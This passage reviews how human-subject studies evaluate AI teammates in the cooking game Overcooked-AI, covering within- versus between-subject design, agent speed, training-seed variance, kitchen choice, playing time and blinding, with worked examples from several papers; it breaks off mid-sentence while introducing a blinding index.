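# Human-subject evaluation of AI coordination partners: blinding, ordering, rankings and their limits

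## The cooking game, the AI partners and a study session from start to finish

Zero-shot coordination is the ability of an AI agent to work well with a teammate it has never trained or practiced with. Researchers usually test for it with human subjects. A few dozen people play a short cooperative computer game with one or more AI agents while the researchers record the scores, and in many studies the participants also say which agent they preferred. The agent a participant plays with is called the partner, and the training procedure that produced it is called the method. One game dominates this work. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination use it.

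### The kitchen

The game is Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built it because existing test environments did not make coordination hard enough. Two players, each controlling a cook, share a small kitchen laid out as a grid of square tiles. Some tiles are bare floor, and the rest hold counters, pots, a serving hatch, and dispensers with unlimited onions or dishes. At every time step, each player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on the tile the player faces.

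To make a soup, the players carry three onions to a pot, one at a time. The soup then cooks for 20 time steps. One player fetches a dish, fills it at the pot and takes it to the serving hatch, which earns the team 20 points. Both players receive the same 20 points, whoever did the work. Each soup takes nine interactions (three onions picked up, three dropped in, one dish, one filling, one delivery) plus the walking in between. Only deliveries earn points in the standard game, so a soup still in the pot when time runs out is worth nothing, and the team score for a round is always a multiple of 20.

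Two players rarely make soup twice as fast as one, because they cannot stand on the same tile and the kitchens are tight. Each kitchen map, or layout, makes coordination difficult in a different way. Cramped Room is a small shared space where the players bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player has a separate work area, one better placed for onions and the other for deliveries. Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither player can finish a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the quick way to move onions is to pass them across a long central counter, which some players don't think of doing.

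Coordination Ring is the layout that matters most for the study described below. Onions, dishes and the serving hatch are at the bottom left, the pots are at the top right, and a loop of floor one tile wide runs around a counter in the middle. The players have to move every onion from one corner to the other. If one walks clockwise and the other counterclockwise, they meet head-on and one has to back up. They can avoid this if both walk clockwise, if both walk counterclockwise, or if one leaves onions on the middle counter for the other to collect. Any of these arrangements works if both players follow it.

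### Why a good score with a copy says little about people

In self-play, an agent learns the game by playing repeatedly with a copy of itself. The resulting pair scores very well, but it needs only one of the many workable conventions and never has to play with someone who follows a different one. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, call the result convention overfitting. Carroll and colleagues saw it in several kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, their self-play agents used only the top pot, so an agent would wait there for a soup while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents always moved in one direction for any given part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

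Self-play had beaten experts at Go and StarCraft, and Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why it has this weakness in cooperative games. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for the best possible opponent might expect 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human errs. In a cooperative game, the agent plans for the best possible teammate and expects 8 points, but if the human errs it gets 1, the worst outcome available. Unlike an opponent's mistake, which helps the agent, a teammate's mistake hurts both players, and it hurts them more when the agent's plan didn't allow for it.

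In the same paper, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 60 people (38 men, 19 women and 3 others, aged 20 to 59) recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played with one of three agents. One was trained through self-play, one with a model of human play, and one through population-based training, in which a handful of agents train with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst. Everyone played all five layouts in the same order, for 400 time steps each. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. An analysis of variance showed a significant effect of agent type (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01), and pairwise comparisons favoured the human-model agent over self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01).

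The p-values make that result look more solid than it is. Carroll and colleagues inspected the recordings by hand and discarded 41 of roughly 300 games. In some, the participant did nothing or the recording stopped early. In many others, the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would break. With all the data kept, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06), although the advantage over population-based training remains significant. The appendix also contains an error in the overall test on the full data. It reports F(2, 250) = 4.10 with p < .01, but that F statistic gives p of about .018. Both analyses also count games where they should count people. The 224 degrees of freedom come from 60 participants with five games each, and the model as described has no term for the participant, which tends to make p-values too small when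 each person meets only one agent.

The direction of the finding has held up, though. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study, with 114 participants, in which an agent trained with a human model again outscored a self-play agent when paired with people (p < .001).

Most comparisons in this field are run without human players, because testing with people is slow and expensive. Researchers use a simulated stand-in instead, usually one made by behaviour cloning (BC), in which a network learns from recordings to predict which action a player took in each situation. Carroll and colleagues had between 12 and 17 usable recordings of human pairs per layout, split them in half and trained a separate model on each half. One model served as a training partner for the third agent above. The other, the "human proxy", played the human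 in the tests. They had already dropped very poor games from the recordings, and because the models often got stuck, they added a rule that made a model act at random if it stayed in one place for three steps. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the models still played well below the human average.

Above all, such a stand-in can't learn. It responds to a given situation the same way in the last minute of play as in the first. A person in Cramped Room soon notices that the agent always leaves the pot by the same route, and steps out of its way. Carroll and colleagues guess that the differences between agents were smaller with people than in simulation because participants, unlike the proxy, worked out how to handle the awkward agents.

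People also cover for a weak partner by doing the job themselves, which is why Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected ratings as well as scores in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. Two partners can earn similar totals while one of them leaves the human doing most of the cooking. A proxy cannot supply preference ratings. Its scores can also mislead when the agent under test learned from a similar model, because the agent can exploit quirks that the two models share, so Liang and colleagues did not use proxy scores to judge such agents.

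Self-play has improved since 2019. Carroll and colleagues suspected that training an agent on many different kitchens might push it towards more general habits. Zhang and colleagues credit Jha and colleagues with showing that agents trained by self-play across many generated environments do work better with new human partners. But in a simpler foraging task, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent trained this way still lost points with an unfamiliar partner.

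### The methods that recur

Most studies include self-play and behaviour cloning as baselines. The other methods expose an agent to more variety than it would get from playing with a copy of itself, and they differ mainly in where that variety comes from.

- FCP (fictitious co-play), from Strouse and colleagues, trains a pool of self-play agents from different random starting points, saves each one at an early, middle and final stage, and then trains a new agent to play well with the whole pool.
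- MEP (maximum entropy population-based training), from Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, rewards the pool for varied behaviour and gives the final agent extra practice with the pool members it does worst with.
- HSP (hidden-utility self-play), from Yu and colleagues, fills the pool with agents that have private rewards of their own, such as a penalty for picking up onions.
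- GAMMA (generative agent modeling for multi-agent adaptation), from Liang and colleagues, fits a generative model to recorded play, by people or by agents, and draws new simulated partners from it for training.
- CooT (Coordination Transformer), from Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It takes in the last five rounds with the current partner and predicts the action that would suit that partner best, with no further training during play.

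Yu and colleagues explain the need for private rewards with a kitchen that offers both onion soup and tomato soup. The tomatoes are further away, so every agent in an FCP pool learned to cook only onions. The final agent, trained with that pool, kept fetching onions even when its partner was clearly making tomato soup, and they ended up with a pot of mixed ingredients worth nothing. Including early, clumsy snapshots of self-play agents in the pool doesn't represent a person who prefers tomatoes, because that preference isn't a lack of skill.

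The BC partner in the CooT study imitates other AI agents, each trained to play well with a particular simulated partner, whereas BC in Carroll and colleagues' paper imitates people. The CooT study's BC results therefore don't show how well imitating humans works.

### One partner per person, or all of them

Carroll and colleagues used a between-subject design, in which each participant meets only one of the partners being compared. Most later studies used a within-subject design, in which each participant meets all of them. Strouse and colleagues had participants play 20 one-minute rounds with a changing series of partners and asked after every two rounds which of the last two partners they preferred. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play a 200-step game with each of six methods.

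In a between-subject design, each person plays with only one partner, so nobody's opinion of a partner can depend on an earlier one. But this design needs more people, because some participants are better at keyboard games than others, and those differences get mixed into the comparison between partners. A within-subject study compares the same person's results with different partners, so differences in general skill cancel out.

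If r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from some people being better players than others, and k is the number of partners, a between-subject study needs roughly k / (1 − r) times as many participants as a within-subject one to measure the score difference between two partners equally precisely. With four partners and an illustrative r of one half, that is eight times as many, or 288 people instead of 36. Each of the 288 would play for a quarter of the time, so total playing time only doubles, but the researchers must recruit, instruct and pay eight times as many people. Participants in a between-subject study also cannot rank the partners, since each person plays with only one.

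The within-subject design has drawbacks. Participants get better at the game during the session, which helps later partners (a learning effect). A partner may also look good only because the previous one was very bad, or do worse because the participant has picked up habits that suited an earlier partner (carryover). Participants also get tired, and because session length is limited, each added partner leaves less playing time for the others.

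### One session of the CooT study

Wang and colleagues used a within-subject design to compare four partners: CooT, HSP, MEP and BC. They recruited 36 participants, 27 men and 9 women, seven of whom had played the commercial Overcooked before. Everyone played in Coordination Ring, which they chose because it requires players to both navigate and share out ingredients.

A session begins with the participant reading and signing a consent form, which covers the purpose of the study, the payment of about 6 to 7 US dollars for roughly half an hour, and the four agents to expect in one layout. The participant then fills in a questionnaire and adjusts the seat and the distance to the screen. Next, an instruction screen explains the rules and the controls, which are the arrow keys to move and the space bar to interact. The participant's cook wears a grey hat, and the partner's hat has another colour.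 The participant is asked to remember partners by hat colour because the study hides which method controls each one.

The same instruction screen describes a session with three layouts and seven agents in each, which contradicts the consent form and doesn't match the sessions participants actually played. Wang and colleagues built their platform on the evaluation toolkit ZSC-Eval, and the text may well be left over from another study. The error is probably harmless, but participants who believed it would have expected a much longer session and perhaps paced themselves for one.

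Participants first warm up in a simple kitchen, where scores do not count. They then play four blocks, one with each partner, in random order. Each block has eight consecutive rounds of 200 time steps. Wang and colleagues report about 5.3 minutes of play per partner, which works out at 40 seconds a round, or five time steps a second.

| Stage | What the participant does | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Reads and signs the form, fills in a questionnaire, adjusts the seat | once |
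| Instructions | Reads the rules and controls | once |
| Warm-up | Practises in a simple kitchen, unscored | once |
| Block of play | Plays eight rounds of 200 steps with one partner | four times, about 5.3 minutes each |
| Questions after a block | Rates the partner, writes a comment, places the partner in the ranking | four times |
| Close | Confirms the final ranking | once |

The four blocks total 32 rounds and about 21 minutes of play. A session lasts about 30 minutes, which leaves about nine minutes for everything else, including the four sets of questions.

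Playing eight rounds in a row with one partner is unusual. Wang and colleagues modified the toolkit to allow it because CooT carries information over from one round to the next. CooT enters its first round with an empty record and adds each round as it ends. The record holds five rounds, so it is full from the sixth round on. The participant is also learning over these eight rounds and may well have figured out the partner by the third or fourth.

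At the end of each block, the participant rates the partner on collaboration and adaptivity and writes an open comment, which makes 144 comments across the study. The participant then ranks the partners met so far by how well each one cooperated, dragging their figures into order on the screen with the best at the top. According to the consent form, this happens after every "round", but that evidently means a block, since the form describes adding the current agent to the ranking each time. After the first block there is only one figure, so there is nothing to rank. The participant places each later partner anywhere in the existing order and confirms the list after adding the fourth.

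## Making AI partners comparable: speed, training runs, kitchens and playing time

By the end of a CooT session, the participant has ranked four trained agents, identified by hat colour. Each agent played at a fixed speed, in a single kitchen, for about five minutes. Wang and colleagues want to use this ranking to compare training methods, but an agent can also come first because its speed suits people, because its training run happened to turn out well, or because the kitchen or the amount of playing time favours it.

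### Speed

An AI agent can act at every time step, but a person can't when the steps are very short. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, a method in which the agent works out during play what type of partner it has. The study's cooking game runs at ten steps a second, and people manage only three or four actions in that time, so an agent that acts at every step is about three times as fast as its partner. Other studies run more slowly. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), which presents the toolkit that Wang and colleagues adapted, fits 400 steps into about a minute, or nearly seven a second. The CooT study's kitchen ran at five steps a second, and *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) describes one that runs at four. These last two speeds keep the agent close to human pace.

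Computing time matters much less here. CooT takes 2.41 milliseconds to choose an action and the behaviour-cloning agent takes 0.54, but each step in that study lasts 200 milliseconds, so no participant could have noticed the difference.

Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, changed only the speed of an agent. They trained one self-play agent and paired it with people recruited on Mechanical Turk, who each played 20 rounds. In the first of two studies, the agent acted at every frame. In the second, it paused between actions for intervals sampled from recordings of human pairs. After excluding participants for missing data, unfinished rounds or not taking part in the cooking, they analysed 91 people who played with the agent at its native speed and 85 who played with it at the human-like speed. They compared these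 mixed teams with 62 human pairs and with pairs of the agent and its copy.

Their main measure is a complementarity ratio:

ratio = soups delivered by mixed teams / soups delivered by the better of the two unmixed teams

The unmixed teams are the human pairs and the AI pairs. A ratio above 1 would mean that a human and an AI agent together do better than either kind of unmixed team. The ratio was 0.13 at native speed and 0.75 at human-like speed.

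The ratio is nearly six times higher at human-like speed, but its denominator is also smaller. At native speed, the AI pairs outperformed the human pairs, so the mixed teams were compared with the AI pairs. Slowing the agent down also slowed the AI pairs, which then did no better than the human pairs (p = .99). Suppose the human pairs delivered 10 soups and the fast AI pairs delivered 30. The mixed teams would then have delivered about 4 soups at native speed (0.13 × 30) and 7.5 at human-like speed (0.75 × 10), so slowing the agent would have nearly doubled their output. If the fast AI pairs had delivered 58 soups, the mixed teams would have delivered about 7.5 at either speed. Roessling and colleagues don't report the soup counts behind the ratios, but they say that matching the speeds did not improve overall team performance.

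The division of labour did change. With the fast agent, people placed more onions, filled more dishes and made more deliveries than the agent did. With the slowed agent, roles emerged. The agent placed more onions, while people filled more dishes and made more deliveries. A separate measure of how evenly the two shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39 (p < .001).

Roessling and colleagues offer a likely reason why the agent did less of the work when it was faster, which they list as a limitation. They had trained it with a partner that acted as often as it did. A person acts only a few times a second, so at native speed the agent had a teammate who mostly stood still, and its training had included little or none of that. The result at native speed therefore reflects both a partner too fast for people and an agent in a situation its training did not cover. Roessling and colleagues suggest training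 agents at a range of speeds to separate these effects. They also ran the two speeds as separate studies, so differences between the two groups of participants may have contributed.

A study that compares methods needs to give every partner the same speed, but that may not be enough, because one method may produce agents that cope with a slow teammate while another produces agents that get stuck.

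The TALENTS study limited all of its agents to a human rate of action. This keeps people from being overwhelmed, but it creates a milder version of the same problem. The agents had learned to act at every step, and the slowdown may hinder their long-term planning, according to the paper. Researchers could instead make the game wait until both players have chosen an action. This would remove any speed advantage, but it would also remove the time pressure. People could think before every move, so avoiding a collision in a narrow corridor would take planning rather than timing. Results from such a game may not carry over to one that runs in real time.

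### Training runs

A training run starts from random numbers, and the seed that generates them affects what the trained agent does. Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents in the same way from different seeds. In Coordination Ring, when an agent was holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some of the eight preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise trip, and others preferred to go right, which starts a counterclockwise one. A participant who likes to walk clockwise would work well with some of these agents and keep bumping into the others, even though the training method was the same.

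Scores can vary widely between training runs of the same method. Wang and colleagues trained each of their methods three times and tested the agents with simulated partners in Coordination Ring. HSP, which trains with partners that have private rewards, averaged 41.1 points, with a standard deviation of 10.0 between its three runs. MEP, which rewards its training partners for varied behaviour, averaged 40.3 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but for HSP it evidently matters which run a participant gets.

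Wang and colleagues describe the partners in their human study as four agents, which suggests one training run per method. With people, HSP averaged 12.5 points less than MEP, although the two had been practically level in simulation. HSP agents may be worse with people in general, or this particular HSP agent may have been a poor one. Testing more people with the same agent would not settle it. If s is the standard deviation between training runs, p the standard deviation between participants, m the number of runs and n the number of participants, the standard error of a method's average score is roughly

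√(s²/m + p²/n)

If s is 10 points, as for HSP, and p is 20 points, chosen for illustration, the standard error with one run and 36 participants is 10.5 points. Increasing the number of participants to 1,000 only reduces it to 10.0, whereas using eight runs with the original 36 participants reduces it to 4.9.

Zhang and colleagues used eight training runs per method. Their method, CECP (Cross-Environment Co-Play), first trains a pool of self-play agents across many computer-generated kitchens. It then trains a final agent, also across many kitchens, to cooperate with that pool and to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating the partner's actions. The researchers recruited 73 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and randomly assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. After a tutorial, everyone played one 200-step round with each of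 six methods in random order: CECP, its predecessor CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE. CoMeDi trains with a pool of partners chosen for having different conventions, and PACE rewards an agent for finding out what kind of partner it has. For each method, the software randomly picked one of the eight trained agents. After each round, participants rated seven statements, such as "The agent frequently got in my way," on a five-point scale.

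CECP earned significantly higher team scores than all five other methods. Participants also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less obstructive.

These results describe what the CECP method tends to produce, which is what someone choosing a training method wants to know. A study with one agent per method evaluates only that agent, which suits a developer who plans to release it. One drawback of using a pool is that two participants who disagree about CECP may have played with different CECP agents. Another is that each agent plays with few people. With 73 participants and eight agents, each CECP agent played with about nine people. FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE had separate agents for each kitchen, so each of those agents played with only four or five. These numbers are enough to average out a lucky training run but too small to show which runs were lucky.

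Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), who introduced CEC in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, also drew an agent with a different seed for every round. They trained every method for 3 billion steps, so that differences between partners could not come from unequal amounts of training. Participants played through NiceWebRL, a toolkit Carvalho (2025) built for putting such games online.

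Researchers who can use only one run per method still have to choose which one. If they train three and keep the best, it will on average score about 0.85 standard deviations higher than a typical run, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed. For HSP in Coordination Ring, that is more than 8 points. Choosing the best run does little harm if they do it for every method, although methods whose scores vary more between runs gain more. If they do it only for their own method, the selection alone may make that method look better than the others.

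### Kitchens

Which of two methods scores higher can depend on the kitchen. Wang and colleagues tested methods with simulated partners in five kitchens. Bothway Coordination is a variant of Forced Coordination in which both players can reach the onions and pots but only one can reach the dishes and the serving hatch. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Kitchen | BC | MEP | HSP | CooT |
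|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 26.2 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 38.3 |
| Coordination Ring with onions and tomatoes | 9.0 | 16.6 | 29.4 | 46.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 10.8 | 1.9 | 21.4 | 28.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 108.8 | 127.4 | 134.0 | 129.5 |
| Bothway Coordination | 99.0 | 22.8 | 55.0 | 101.9 |

MEP beats behaviour cloning by 14 points in Coordination Ring but loses to it by 76 in Bothway Coordination. The human study used only Coordination Ring, so a participant who ranked MEP above behaviour cloning might well have done the opposite in another kitchen. But the choice of kitchen does not seem to have favoured CooT. In simulation, CooT does worst relative to the others in Coordination Ring, where it scores slightly below both MEP and HSP.

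The TALENTS study found a similar reversal with simulated partners. Its baseline was an agent trained directly against the same population of partners that TALENTS learned from. TALENTS scored 842 points to the baseline's 470 in an open kitchen, but 57 to the baseline's 79 in a forced-coordination kitchen, where neither player can finish a soup alone. The paper attributes TALENTS's lower score there to training with many clumsy or uncooperative partners, who stop the whole team from making progress and leave the agent with too little reward to learn from.

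Agents also differ in whether they have trained in the test kitchen. Jha and colleagues had people play with some agents that had trained only in a different kitchen, and participants consistently rated these the most frustrating. In the CECP study, Zhang and colleagues kept both test kitchens out of the training of CECP and CEC, while the other four methods trained in the kitchen where they were tested. This disadvantage makes CECP's higher scores more impressive.

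Testing in more kitchens takes time, and Jha and colleagues used only two of the usual five because of the expense, picking the two they considered hardest. Researchers have found several ways to spread the cost:

- Zhang and colleagues and the TALENTS study gave each participant one kitchen, chosen at random. Each session stays short, but only a fraction of the participants sees any given kitchen, and nobody can say whether a favourite in one would remain a favourite in another.
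- *ZSC-Eval* had 145 people play with seven agents in two kitchens, for 14 rounds in all, and collected a separate ranking for each kitchen.
- *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) took 130 students through five kitchens but had each of them meet only two partners, its own method, COLE, and one of four others. The kitchens always came in the same order, so the paper compares scores only within a kitchen.
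- *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) had 30 people play with three partners in three kitchens, and asked about each partner once, after all three kitchens.

Asking only once can hide differences between kitchens. If a partner is excellent in two kitchens and hopeless in the third, the participant still gives a single set of answers and decides, probably without noticing, how much the third kitchen counts. Asking about each kitchen separately would have shown the difference but tripled the number of questionnaires.

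### Playing time

The time a participant spends with each partner varies as much as the number of kitchens.

| Study | Participants | Partners each | Kitchens each | Play with each partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 6 | 1 | one round of 200 steps |
| *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* | 130 | 2 | 5 | one round per kitchen |
| *ZSC-Eval* | 145 | 7 | 2 | one round of 400 steps per kitchen |
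| *Beyond Partner Diversity* | 30 | 3 | 3 | one round of 400 steps per kitchen |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | 4 | 1 | eight rounds of 200 steps |
| TALENTS study | 119 | 3 | 1 | one round of 2,400 steps |

A short round gives a coarse score. The better agents in Coordination Ring average around 40 points in 200 steps, which is two soups. A third soup raises the score by half, and it may be delivered just a second before or after the deadline. These differences in timing average out over many participants, but each participant forms an impression from only two or three deliveries and any collisions along the way.

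The TALENTS study used long rounds partly to reduce this randomness. Each four-minute game has twelve times as many steps as a 200-step round. The games are also more demanding than the standard game, with two recipes, three kinds of cooking station, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast deliveries. Participants, recruited on Prolific and CloudResearch, played one game with each of three agents in random order. The agents were TALENTS, the baseline trained directly on the same population, and GAMMA, which draws its training partners from a generative model. After each game, participants filled in questionnaires on workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction.

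TALENTS had significantly higher team scores than both other agents (F(2, 166) = 5.76). Its fluency and trust ratings were significantly higher than the baseline's but not GAMMA's. These results come from fewer than the full 119 participants, because the researchers removed games by inactive participants and questionnaires from people who failed attention checks. Judging from the degrees of freedom, about 86 people remain in the analysis of scores and about 64, just over half, in the analysis of ratings.

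Long games also suit TALENTS because it updates its estimate of its partner's type at every step and can therefore adapt within a single game. Other agents, such as CooT, adapt only from one round to the next, and a study with one round per partner cannot measure this ability. CooT's record of earlier play is empty in the first round, so a participant who played only that round would have judged CooT without seeing its distinguishing feature.

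The record also takes time to become useful. In Coordination Ring with simulated partners, CooT averaged 33.9 points when its record held one round and 41.1 when it held five. Across all five kitchens, it kept improving for about 15 rounds with the same simulated partner. When Wang and colleagues suddenly swapped the partner for one with different habits, CooT needed up to six rounds to recover. Eight rounds with each human participant were therefore enough to show some adaptation, but probably not all of it. A rising score over those rounds would not prove that the agent had adapted, because the participant was learning too.

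Short tests may also have put PACE at a disadvantage. It scored 313 points in the TALENTS study's simulated games, compared with 344 for the baseline, and the paper attributes this to PACE being built to adapt across games rather than within one. That explains only part of the result, because Wang and colleagues gave their version of PACE 50 rounds in a row with each simulated partner, and it hardly improved.

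The way people share work with an agent can change as they play, even if the agent stays the same. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) reports an earlier trial of the software in which 23 people each played 20 rounds in Cramped Room with one fixed self-play agent. Team scores showed no significant trend, but people gradually took over more of the deliveries. A person asked about the agent after the first round and again after the twentieth would have been describing two different ways of sharing the work.

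How long participants should play depends on what the researchers want to know. One round with a stranger directly tests zero-shot coordination. By the eighth round of a CooT block, the participant and the agent have practised together for more than four minutes, so Wang and colleagues describe what CooT does as few-shot adaptation. *NestRL* (2026), which studies how people and agents adapt to each other, gave its 25 participants ten games with each agent. An agent that starts badly but improves quickly could come last in a one-round study and first in a ten-game study, and both rankings would be correct.

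## Hiding which AI partner is which

What participants believe about a partner can change how they play with it and how they judge it afterwards. Blinding means withholding information that could shape those beliefs. Researchers can hide the name of the training method, which partner they developed, whether a partner is a human or an AI, and whether the participant has met the partner before.

Information about a partner's identity can bias a study. A name can raise expectations before the partner has made a move. Participants who know which partner the researchers built may favour it out of politeness. If they know that a partner is an AI, they may cooperate with it less than they would with a person. If they recognise a partner from earlier in the session, they may repeat their first judgement instead of forming a new one.

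### Do method names matter to lay participants?

An AI partner's full name could influence what participants expect from it, but hiding a bare abbreviation such as MEP or HSP is probably pointless because most participants have never heard of it. CooT stands for Coordination Transformer, and COLE, which *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* introduced, stands for Cooperative Open-ended Learning. The CooT and COLE studies both asked participants how well each partner worked with them. Participants who saw the full names would have been comparing a "coordination" or "cooperative" partner with one called "behaviour cloning" or "self-play", and might well have expected more from the first.

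Some participants may also have heard about the project beforehand. The COLE study recruited students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where several of the researchers worked, so a few could have known about it. Participants can also talk to each other. If one tells a friend that CooT is the good partner, this could bias the friend's ratings if the session shows the partners' names.

Neither study compared named with unnamed partners, so the size of the effect is unknown. A better reason to hide names is that they can reveal which partner belongs to the researchers. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this kind of favouritism in 450 interviews in Bangalore. People were about two and a half times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. Those interviews were face to face,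 and the favouritism is probably weaker in an online game.

The consent form in the COLE study tells participants that their partner in the practice game will be a behaviour-cloning agent. Naming the algorithm did little harm, because that agent was not one of those participants later compared. Wang and colleagues used a nearly identical form for the CooT study but left out the algorithm's name, which they had more reason to hide because behaviour cloning was one of their four partners.

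### Colours and servers

In both studies, participants told partners apart by the colour of the cook's hat. Wang and colleagues also randomised the colours, so one participant's blue partner might be CooT and another's might be MEP. Each partner's colour has to stay the same within a session because participants need it to find that partner in the ranking list.

Suppose that 4 of 36 participants put a partner first only because they like its red hat. If CooT always wears red, it gains all four first places, and recruiting ten times as many people raises that to forty instead of removing the bias. If the software reassigns the colours for each participant, each of the four methods gains about one of those first places. Fixed colours also make the methods identifiable, because after a few sessions an experimenter knows that red is the new method, and participants can tell their friends that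 red is the good one.

Randomly assigned colours can still be spread unevenly across methods. With four colours and 36 participants, each method gets the red hat nine times on average, but anything from 4 to 14 times would be unsurprising. Rotating the colours according to a fixed scheme would give each method the red hat exactly nine times.

The COLE study doesn't mention reassigning the hat colours. Every participant met the study's own agent, so a fixed colour could have helped or hurt that agent in every comparison.

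Colour alone is also a risky label because a few percent of men have trouble telling red from green. The 27 men in the CooT study probably included one or two who do, and they may have ranked the wrong partner if the hats included both colours. Adding a shape or letter to each hat, and reassigning it along with the colour, would prevent this.

In their comments, participants in the CooT study often referred to partners by number. CooT was agent 3 to one participant, agent 1 to another and agent 4 to a third, so the numbers alone did not reveal the method.

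An experimenter who knows which partner is new may reveal it, even if the labels hide it, by watching that block more closely or sounding more interested when asking about it. An automated server removes most of these cues. On the platform that the COLE study introduced, the participant's browser sends each key press to a server, which computes the agent's action, updates the game and stores the record. The software also picks the partners and presents the questionnaires, so nobody in contact with the participant has to know which agent is playing. Researchers still need to check the software, since a web address or file name can contain the name of a method.

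### The same partner in another colour

Researchers sometimes want a second opinion on the same partner, unaffected by the first. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) used a disguise to get one in *Human-AI Collaboration*. In their game, a human and an AI agent move around a circular area and collect points by intercepting moving targets, which disappear once either player catches them. Their five agents are all based on the same planning algorithm. One ignores the human's actions. The other four avoid any target the human has clicked on, and three of these follow a further rule, such as staying in the other half of the area or going for the least valuable targets.

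Each of the 287 participants in the analysis played with two of the five agents, the same two in both blocks. One block had up to 5 targets on the screen at a time, and the other had up to 15. In each block, participants played a three-minute round with each agent, rated both and chose the one they preferred.

Each agent had two colour versions, because participants who recognised the agents could have repeated their earlier choice, which would have hidden any effect of the number of targets. The instructions referred to a green and a purple bot in the first two rounds, and a copper and a blue bot in the last two. The different number of targets made it even harder to compare an agent with its earlier version, so participants had good reason to think they had met four agents.

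Mayer and colleagues don't report whether the disguise worked. The agent that ignored the human often took targets the participant was already heading for, so some people may have recognised it whatever its colour. The researchers could have asked participants at the end how many different bots they had met. An answer of "two" would have suggested the disguise had failed.

Even when participants can't tell which AI partner is which, two choices by the same person aren't independent, because both reflect that person's tastes. Mayer and colleagues fitted separate preference models for the two settings, so no participant counted twice in the same model.

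The CooT study had to keep each partner's colour the same within a block, because participants needed to know they were playing all eight rounds with the same partner to judge how well it adapted. But researchers could test how far to trust the rankings by adding a second copy of one partner under another colour. If participants often ranked the two copies far apart, much of the ranking would reflect chance or the order in which they met the partners.

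### Who was blind in the CooT study

Wang and colleagues describe the order of their agents as "randomized and double-blind to eliminate ordering effects". In a drug trial, "double-blind" usually means that neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know who is getting which treatment. Here, it would mean that neither the participants nor the people running the sessions knew which method controlled which partner.

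The procedure supports the claim that participants were blinded. They saw colours instead of method names, and nothing in the consent form or the instructions identifies the researchers' own agent. The paper doesn't say who ran the sessions or what they knew. The consent form's instruction to adjust the seat suggests a laboratory with someone present, but the COLE study's form has the same sentence and that study took place online, so the wording may have been copied with the software. If the server chose the partners and no experimenter could see the assignment, the sessions may well have been double-blind.

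The analysis was not blinded, since even the prompt for the language model that sorted the comments listed the methods by name. Analysts who know which method is which can bias a result unintentionally, particularly when they decide what to exclude. The COLE study excluded 18 of its 148 questionnaires, some because they were incomplete and others because of scores such as zero on everything. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, the advantage over self-play was significant only after such exclusions. Researchers can reduce the risk of bias by replacing method names with codes and looking up the codes only after they have settled the exclusions. If someone has to watch recordings, the software can hide the agent and show only what the human did.

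Blinding deals with expectations, but it cannot eliminate ordering effects, because participants improve with practice whether or not they know the methods. The random order deals with those effects. A methods section would be clearer if it replaced the term "double-blind" with a statement of who did not know what. For example, it could say that participants and the assistant in the room did not know which method each hat colour stood for, but the analyst did.

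### What behaviour gives away

Two AI partners can't be made to behave identically, the way a placebo can be made to look and taste like the drug, because their behaviour is what participants judge. Someone who knows the methods may therefore recognise the partners without labels. In the COLE study, for example, the MEP agent always went counterclockwise in Coordination Ring, so any member of the research team could have recognised it within seconds.

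Lay participants cannot connect a partner's habits with a method, but they can guess which partner the researchers favour. The CooT study may have made this easier by asking for a rating of adaptivity after every block, so participants knew from the first questionnaire that the researchers cared about adaptation. Many comments mention it, including "Co-work good, but not learning" about MEP and "DOESN'T IMPROVE" about behaviour cloning. A partner that visibly adjusted to the participant would then have looked like the one the researchers favoured.

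Researchers can test whether blinding worked by asking participants to guess which partners are the researchers' own. They should ask after the final ranking, because the question makes people think about who made each partner. Participants see each partner again and answer "the researchers' own", "a comparison" or "don't know". Neither Wang and colleagues nor the COLE study reports such a test.

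The biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues devised an index for drug trials that suits these answers. For each partner, it is

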